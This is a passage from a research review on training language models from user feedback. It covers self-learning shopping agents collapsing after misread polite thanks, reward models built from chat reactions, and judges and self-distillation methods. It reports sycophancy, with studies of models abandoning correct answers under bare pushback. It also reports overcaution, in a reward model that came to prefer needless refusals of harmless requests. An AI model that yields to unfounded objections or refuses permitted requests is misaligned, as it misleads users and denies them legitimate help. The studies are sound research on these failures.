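Users can also mislead a model by being too kind. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small models that learn every night from the day's work, with nobody checking the results. Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for a product and buys it for a user.

Each day, the model attempted 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts should become lessons. If the judge rejected an attempt, the model tried once more, and a successful second try became a lesson too. At night, the model trained on the new lessons and on lessons from recent days. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 shopping tasks it never trained on.

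When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, the score rose from about 13 out of 100 to 63 in two weeks. When the model judged its own attempts, its score rose at first but then fell back to 27. In five runs that each lasted a year, models that judged themselves after hearing the user's reaction ended with an average score of 5, lower than where they began.

Kongsilp therefore built three versions of a separate model to interpret the user's reaction. Its input includes the request, what the user wrote and what the user did next, such as repeating the request or leaving, but not the shopping model's work. It scores the reaction as exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong or wrong, or it abstains.

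| Version | Training and method | Simulated user | Scores of five runs after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned from existing satisfaction labels, mostly on real conversations | Reacts plainly | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
| 2 | Learned from a larger model's labels, including sarcasm and polite unhappiness | Reacts more like a person | 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
| 3 | First decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict, then scores it | Reacts more like a person | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

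Three of Version 2's five runs collapsed on the first night. In one case, the user had asked for men's loafers and the model had bought nothing. The user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. Version 2 classified this as the highest praise, so the model trained on a failed attempt. After training on a few such attempts, it had almost stopped buying anything.

Under version 3, the model learns only from reactions that clearly judge the result, so it learns nothing from sarcasm, hedging, silence or thanks for the effort. Kongsilp tested versions 2 and 3 on the same recorded reactions, including 589 in which users gave up or complained politely. Version 2 classified 15.8% of these 589 as success, and version 3 only 1.0%. However, version 3 recognised 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for version 2.

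This comparison somewhat favours version 3, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling guide includes an example very close to the loafers message. The number of collapsed runs also depends on other settings. Two version 2 runs collapsed instead of three when Kongsilp changed the nightly training so that long attempts no longer counted for more than short ones and training started only once there were five new lessons.

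### The cost of abstaining

By day 60, the scores of the four successful runs with version 3 had fallen to between 9 and 22, while models trained on true outcomes stayed at about 62. Only 2–10% of the four runs' lessons over that time came from failures, but they received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 a day with a judge that had access to the outcome.

The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause of the decline, but Kongsilp doesn't regard the cause as settled. Runs with version 1 had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks. Limiting the judge that knows the outcome to two lessons a day would test whether the shortage alone causes the decline.

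A developer with many users can spare much more data than a model learning from one person. Suppose a company collects a million objections and its filter abstains on 98% of them. The remaining 20,000 objections still outnumber the 15,000 conversations Li and colleagues used. However, these objections come disproportionately from people who explain themselves clearly, so the model may learn less about the problems of people who don't.

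Abstaining on unclear reactions also can't help when a clear reaction is mistaken. Kongsilp tested version 3 on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service job in which the customer can't see whether the agent changed a booking or an order. Customers often gave clear and sincere thanks for work that had failed, so 80% of the lessons were failures. The larger model's completion rate on its test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

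Bad lessons weren't the only problem in that experiment, since models of that size also fell, to 13%, when trained only on true successes. But the founder, like the customer, can't see the outcome when giving feedback, so even a perfect reading of either one's words can't show whether the answer was right.

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Without the runs judged by true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

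The first night gives better evidence because the models all started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a feedback reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0–3. None of the other 13 ended that low. The first night had only a few lessons, so one bad one could make up most of the training.

Version 3's question about clarity wouldn't detect the founder's defensive pushback, because "You're wrong, the plan is sound" is a clear verdict. In Kongsilp's shopping set-up, the model tries again after a clear rejection. If the second review praised the plan and the founder replied "Perfect, thank you", the praise would become a lesson. It would also form a preference pair with the original warning, and training would favour the praise.

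### Angry users who are right

Anger is an unreliable sign of defensive pushback. Insulted users often sound angry, but an assistant's real mistakes make people angry too. A filter that discounts angry messages would therefore lose many genuine corrections, probably including those about the most harmful mistakes.

It could also discount whole groups of people. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English. For those tweets, the correct labels came only from African American speakers of the dialect. Among the tweets that weren't angry, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, detected anger in 60% of those in the dialect and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made fewer mistakes overall, but it still made them 2.8 times as often on tweets in the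 dialect.

Suppose speakers of the dialect and another group each send 100 calm, valid corrections, and a developer discards every message that SpanEmo labels angry. At those rates, only 40 corrections from the dialect speakers would remain, compared with 75 from the other group, so the assistant would get less feedback about its mistakes with dialect speakers. The exact rates may not carry over, because the tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and only three annotators spoke the dialect. Using a reward model as the filter may not avoid the problem, since *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes a bias against African American Language in reward models too.

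Comparing each message with the same user's earlier messages would be fairer than applying one standard to everyone. Saito and colleagues give the example of a user who wrote in all capitals to ask for an Instagram bio, then replied "SHORTER". The capitals in the reply reveal little about the user's mood, because the first message had them too. One of their methods for finding dissatisfied users looks for unusual messages. Its average precision rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it was also given the user's previous message, compared with 17.8% for guessing. Their other methods of this kind improved by less, while models that classified each message directly gained almost nothing or did worse. Even a perfect method for finding dissatisfied users would not show whether they were right.

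A better approach is to ignore tone and look for something to check. "You read 52 as 25" means the same whether it's polite or not. SLIFT comes close to this by separating the correction from the rest of the message before labelling it, but it still depends on the first step finding the correction. In a check of 300 real conversations, a language model judged that SLIFT had found everything relevant in 89% of them. Li and colleagues didn't report whether SLIFT does worse with angry messages or particular dialects.

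Some people with valid complaints give no reason, and a filter that needs a reason to check will miss those complaints. Abstaining on them does less harm than treating them as wrong, because the model doesn't learn to repeat the rejected answer. SLIFT isn't quite neutral, since it uses these conversations to teach the Specialist to leave answers alone. A developer could instead exclude the conversations from training and have someone review a sample, so that people who write briefly still have some influence.

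None of these experiments tested defensive pushback. Li, Jin, Don-Yehiya and their colleagues used real conversations that may contain some, but nobody labelled it. Kongsilp's more realistic shoppers never rejected a purchase that was exactly right, so the feedback reader never received an unfounded objection to such a purchase.

A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could take a few hundred sound and unsound reviews of business plans and write the same objection to each in calm and angry versions, and in several dialects. Some objections would name an error, and others would demand praise. A good filter would give the calm and angry versions of an objection the same label. It would also accept objections to unsound reviews and reject "you should have said the plan is sound" when the plan loses money.

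## Experiments that ask a model whether the user is right

A filter that reads only the user's message can't detect when "You're wrong, the plan is sound" is false, because the evidence is in the plan. Other methods compare the objection with the request and the answer, either by using a separate language model, called a judge, or by relying on how the model being trained reacts to the objection.

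### Complaints about justified refusals

WildReward, the reward model that Peng and colleagues built from WildChat, uses a judge for one kind of objection. A language model sorts every follow-up into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement (such as a relevant further question) and explicit satisfaction. It must choose neutral when the evidence is weak, and Peng and colleagues discard whatever stays neutral. The reward model learns to predict the other four levels, numbered 1 to 4, and scores an answer by the level it expects:

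$$R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation with its answer and $y$ is the level of the user's reaction. An answer certain to draw an explicit rejection scores 1, and one certain to satisfy the user scores 4.

A user who asks for something dangerous, gets a refusal and protests would otherwise teach the reward model that refusing was wrong. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues add a step called refusal validation, in which the same language model rereads the rejections and error corrections to decide whether the assistant had good reason to refuse. This step changed only about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

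They then retrained a 4-billion-parameter version without this step. They also tried leaving out the about 12,310 positive labels they had added for neutral follow-ups that closely resembled a nearby positive message. In the test, RM-Bench, a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Version of the reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
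|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No refusal validation | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| No added positive labels | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Neither | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without refusal validation, the reward model preferred the harmful answer to the refusal more than 70% of the time. So few labels can have this much effect because refusals are rare and users mostly react to them in the same way. The error rate can therefore be low across the whole dataset but high among refusals, as it can be among corrections of users' mistakes. Correct warnings about business plans may be as rare and unwelcome as refusals.

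The last column shows that, with the corrected labels, the reward model chose the worse answer to a harmless request, presumably a needless refusal, 28% of the time instead of 3%. The average of the two safety scores still rose from 63% to 81%, so the correction helped overall. But a general shift in favour of refusing would produce both changes, so the reward model may have mostly learned to prefer refusals rather than to recognise when they are appropriate.

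A developer who overturned complaints about justified criticism could likewise end up with an assistant that also criticises sound plans. Testing only whether the assistant keeps its valid warnings would miss this, just as the refusal score alone would not have shown the 25-point loss on harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues checked 100 examples from their dataset by hand and found little noise. A random sample of 100 would contain, on average, 0.3 of the relabelled refusals, so the check provides almost no evidence of how often the judge was right about them. The judge also had a fairly easy task, because it could apply general ideas about safety. To overturn the founder's complaint, it would have to work out that the business loses 15 dollars per customer. Refusal validation doesn't cover complaints of that kind, so "You're wrong, the plan is sound" would keep its negative label.

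### Corrections that a judge misses

Extending the check to every complaint would work only if the judge recognised the valid ones. Experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that judges often don't. Gemini 3 Flash's revisions resolved 89% of the complaints in real conversations when it could read them and 70% when it could not. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each pair of revisions without seeing the complaint.

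In 215 cases, only the revision written with the complaint resolved it. The judge preferred that revision in 34% of these cases and the other in 63%, and called the rest a tie. When a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the revisions, the judge preferred the one that resolved the complaint in 54% of 274 such cases.

If a developer kept a complaint only when the judge preferred the answer it led to, then at the first of these rates they would discard two thirds of the complaints that had made a difference, which are the most useful ones for improving the model.

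The 34% figure is uncertain because it relies on another automated check of whether each revision resolved the complaint. That check agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81), but the kappa was only 0.24 on 63 real cases, so some of the 215 supposed fixes may not have worked. Some of the complaints may also have been wrong, in which case the judge was right to prefer the other revision. With planted errors, which avoid both problems, the judge still did little better than chance on Gemini 3 Flash's revisions (54.6%).

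Part of the problem is style. A model that hasn't read the complaint spends more of its revision on tone and layout, and less on content, than one that has, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favours this polish. Judges also miss the same kinds of errors as the models they judge. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, picked Qwen3-8B's corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it could have fixed the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time if it would have needed the complaint. A stronger judge helps, though the developer of the most capable model doesn't have one. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right one of Qwen3-8B's revisions 80.9% of the time, compared with 67.6% when Qwen3-8B judged its own work.

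Asking the judge a narrower question may help more. The judge that did badly had to pick the better of two long answers, while the check that agreed well with people on planted errors had to determine whether a revision carried out one stated fix. A judge is therefore more likely to be right when asked "Did the assistant read 52 dollars as 25?" than when asked which review of the plan is better. However, every complaint about a planted error was true, so the planted-error experiment doesn't measure how often a judge would accept a false complaint.

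The same limit applies to a result about bare pushback. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors it fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B. Even "Nope" is useful when the model has made a mistake, but the same message can lead the model to damage a correct answer.

### Using the model's own reaction

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, hindsight self-distillation, doesn't use a judge. It compares the probability the model assigns to each token of its answer before and after it sees the follow-up. The training signal $A_i$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first, so the method evaluates the answer by how the complaint changes these probabilities.

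Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. They repeated the training with 14,000 random conversations.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
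| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest and depend on the set-up, since Qwen3-8B got worse when Li and colleagues used the same method as a baseline for SLIFT. The method handles changes of subject well. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 times 4, the signal was close to zero throughout.

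Another experiment shows how closely the method follows the user. A simulated user wanted short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, the trained version of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, suited this user better than the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's preference flipped after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style. Adapting like this is right for matters of taste, but it would be a fault if the user were wrong about a fact. Kleine Buening and colleagues reported no test of sycophancy, but they acknowledge that the method can't tell benign signals from adversarial ones and suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback.

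The method's treatment of the founder's complaint depends on whether the model gives in to it. Suppose the original review says that the business "loses" money on each customer, and the model had given that word a probability of 80%. The founder replies, "You're wrong, the plan is sound."

| Model's reaction to the complaint | New probability of "loses" | $A_i$ | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
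| Stands by the warning | 80% | 0 | None |
| Becomes more certain | 90% | +0.12 | The warning becomes more likely |
| Yields | 20% | −1.39 | The warning becomes less likely |

In the last case, a model that used to back down only after a complaint learns to soften its first answer, so founders who would never have complained get the softer answer too. The pressure continues across updates because the method recalculates the probabilities with the newly trained model. The pressure stops only when the complaint no longer changes the answer, which can happen if the first answer already praises the plan.

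One remedy is to control what the model sees in hindsight. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model to solve problems using comments from a separate critic that didn't change during training. Comments tied to particular steps worked best, scoring 5.27 points higher than showing the model a reference solution. These comments lowered the probability of faulty steps and left correct ones alone, whereas a reference solution worded differently from the model's attempt pushed the model to change everything. Comments that a model writes for itself are less reliable. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports that roughly a third of the hints a model wrote about its own attempts were wrong or empty.

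In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a separate judge assess user feedback before training on it. The judge reads the assistant's action and the user's reply, and votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neutral. It also checks whether the reply contains a meaningful correction and, if so, condenses it into a hint for self-distillation. In tests with simulated users, the model adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions.

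This would stop "You're wrong" from becoming a hint, although the complaint could still result in a negative vote on the answer. "You should have said the plan is sound" is harder to stop, because it states exactly how the answer should change. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the judge looks for a usable instruction, and a false reply can contain one.

### How readily models give in

Whether hindsight training spreads yielding depends on how often models already yield. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this and the opposite failure, ignoring good evidence. They call it *unsupported yielding* when a model abandons a right answer after the user objects without giving evidence, and *rational updating* when it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence.

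The experiment tested four small open models on common misconceptions, little-known facts, claims to verify and maths problems. After its first answer, each model received one of three messages. The first named a wrong answer and included the question "Are you sure?" The second supplied a reference note that supported the right answer. The third presented the same note as the user's own opinion. The table averages the results over the four sets of questions.

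| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected when the user states the same note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

For three of the four models, a change of answer is poor evidence that the user was right. These models abandoned right answers under pressure about as often as they accepted good evidence from a user, or more often. The last two columns show that all four models also gave the same correct information less weight when it came from the user, with corrections falling by 7 to 15 points.

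The user in this experiment named an alternative, so the pressure wasn't quite bare pushback. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that for short factual answers, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the alternative the user names. This matters for hindsight training because "the plan is sound" indicates which conclusion the model should favour when it recalculates the original answer, while a bare "that's wrong" gives it little guidance.

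Ma and colleagues then tried to reduce yielding through training. They fine-tuned each model on preference pairs that rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, on pairs that rewarded accepting evidence, or on both. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on the claims to verify cut yielding by 32.9 points, but it also cut rational updating by about 50 points. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since the same kind of training on little-known facts reduced yielding by 41.9 points and improved updating by about 10. Across the three models that yielded most, the trade-off appeared in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least, yielded more on all four datasets after being trained to resist pressure. Training on both kinds of pair failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 combinations.

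One possible explanation is that the two behaviours share neurons. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on the misconceptions, and 32 to 45 of them were the same. Weakening the tendency to yield may therefore weaken the ability to learn from a correction. The study covers only small models. Its evidence always supported the right answer, so it can't show whether a model that accepts evidence would also accept a convincing false note.

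Larger models show a similar link. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent commercial models on multiple-choice questions, with a suggestion from either the user or a source described as trustworthy. The model had initially got half the questions wrong, and on those the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% vs. 78%), but it also followed the trustworthy source much less often (27% vs. 98%). Instructions to resist the user's opinion also made models less responsive to good sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87).

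Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that models give too much weight to a user's claim as evidence, and that seeking approval explains less than people assume. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. If this is right, telling a model that the user will never see its verdict isn't enough to make it an impartial judge of objections.

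### Giving the model room to check

A model may need more than an instant reaction to judge an objection. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Before giving its final answer, the model could write a reply of up to 96 tokens in some runs and 1,024 in others.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
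|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

MMLU covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. With long replies, all three Qwen combinations became more accurate when given a challenge that contained no information. The change for OLMo-2-7B could be due to chance. Longer replies mostly helped models correct wrong answers and had much less effect on how often they gave up right ones.

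Lee derives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. If a share $a$ of the answers were right to begin with, the model abandons a share $k$ of those and corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones, then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,k,$$

which is positive when $a<c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, this break-even point is 76% with long replies and 59% with short ones.

Lee challenged every answer, but users choose which answers to challenge, so for user feedback $a$ should be the share of challenged answers that were right. Huang's data on real conversations suggest 61–71% for answers that disagreed with the user. If Lee's rates applied here too and 71% of the challenged answers were right, reconsidering at length would add about 2.9 points and reconsidering briefly would subtract about 2.4. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, 80% of the objections to unwelcome answers were unfounded.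 At that share, even reconsidering at length would subtract about 2.2 points, because so few of the challenged answers would be wrong.

Hindsight self-distillation gives the model as little room to reason as the short replies do, or even less. It recalculates the probabilities of the original words as soon as the model has read the complaint, without having the model work through the plan again. A developer could instead have the model write out a full reconsideration, and use the complaint for training only if this turned up a specific error. No published experiment seems to have tried this combination.

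Reconsidering might not help with every kind of question. *Not One Belief* found that with short factual answers, empty challenges turned right answers into wrong ones but didn't correct wrong answers, and asking again didn't correct them either. A likely reason is that a model can redo a calculation or rule out options, but thinking longer doesn't supply a date it never learned. If so, reconsidering is more likely to help with the founder's 15-dollar loss than with a disputed date.

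Lee also found no easy way to stop the models from abandoning right answers while still letting them correct wrong ones. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without writing any reply, adjusting its internal activations stopped it from abandoning right answers, but corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect with short replies. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. Lee tested only small, compressed models on multiple-choice questions, with one wording of the challenge.

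### Checks outside the model

Some objections can be tested without relying on a model's opinion. If a user says that a program doesn't work, a developer can run it. Wang and colleagues use test results, error messages and other output this way when training agents that write code or operate a computer. A test result is much harder to influence than a model's judgment, but tests cover only what someone thought to check, so a program can pass them all and still not do what the user asked for.

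For factual disputes, the system can consult a source. Ma and colleagues found that this isn't enough on its own, since the models they tested corrected only 54–64% of their wrong answers on average when given a supporting note. The source can also be wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models were especially likely to accept a false answer returned by a lookup tool. Most were swayed nearly as much when the user merely reported that the tool had returned it. A system that checks objections should therefore do the lookup itself rather than rely on a user's statement such as "I checked, and the plan is profitable."

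The best field evidence comes from a training programme for emergency call-takers in Nashville. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes an AI system that plays the caller and then grades the trainee against 1,651 requirements of the agency's protocol. Trainees can report a grade as a system error. Quality staff compare each report with the recording, the activity log and the protocol before any developer acts on it.

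Over six months and 1,120 sessions, trainees blamed the system in 28.24% of error reports for what the evidence showed was their own mistake. These disputes became more common as the scenarios got harder (correlation 0.75). Chen and Ma conclude that acting on such reports would have weakened the training. But most reports weren't like this, so ignoring trainees' objections would also have been a mistake.

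Chen and Ma attribute the unfounded reports to stress and psychological defence, but their main example fits an honest misunderstanding just as well. A trainee asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without confirming it. The trainee, who believed that asking was enough, then complained about getting no credit for verifying the address. The staff could settle the report from the recording without knowing which explanation was right. The figures come from a single agency with a detailed protocol, and most conversations with an AI assistant have nothing comparable to check against.

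A more dependable judge could work like Chen and Ma's grading system, which asks the language model only narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address, and uses formal rules to combine the answers with the order and timing of events. On 1,244 real calls, this approach agreed with experts 94–96% of the time, compared with 88% for the best version that relied on a language model alone.

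The founder's complaint could go through a similar process. A language model would find the advertising cost and the income per customer in the plan, and a program would subtract one from the other. No rule can settle some objections, such as whether a cover letter sounds arrogant. In that case, a developer could ask several impartial raters to read the letter, and leave the objection out of training if they disagree.
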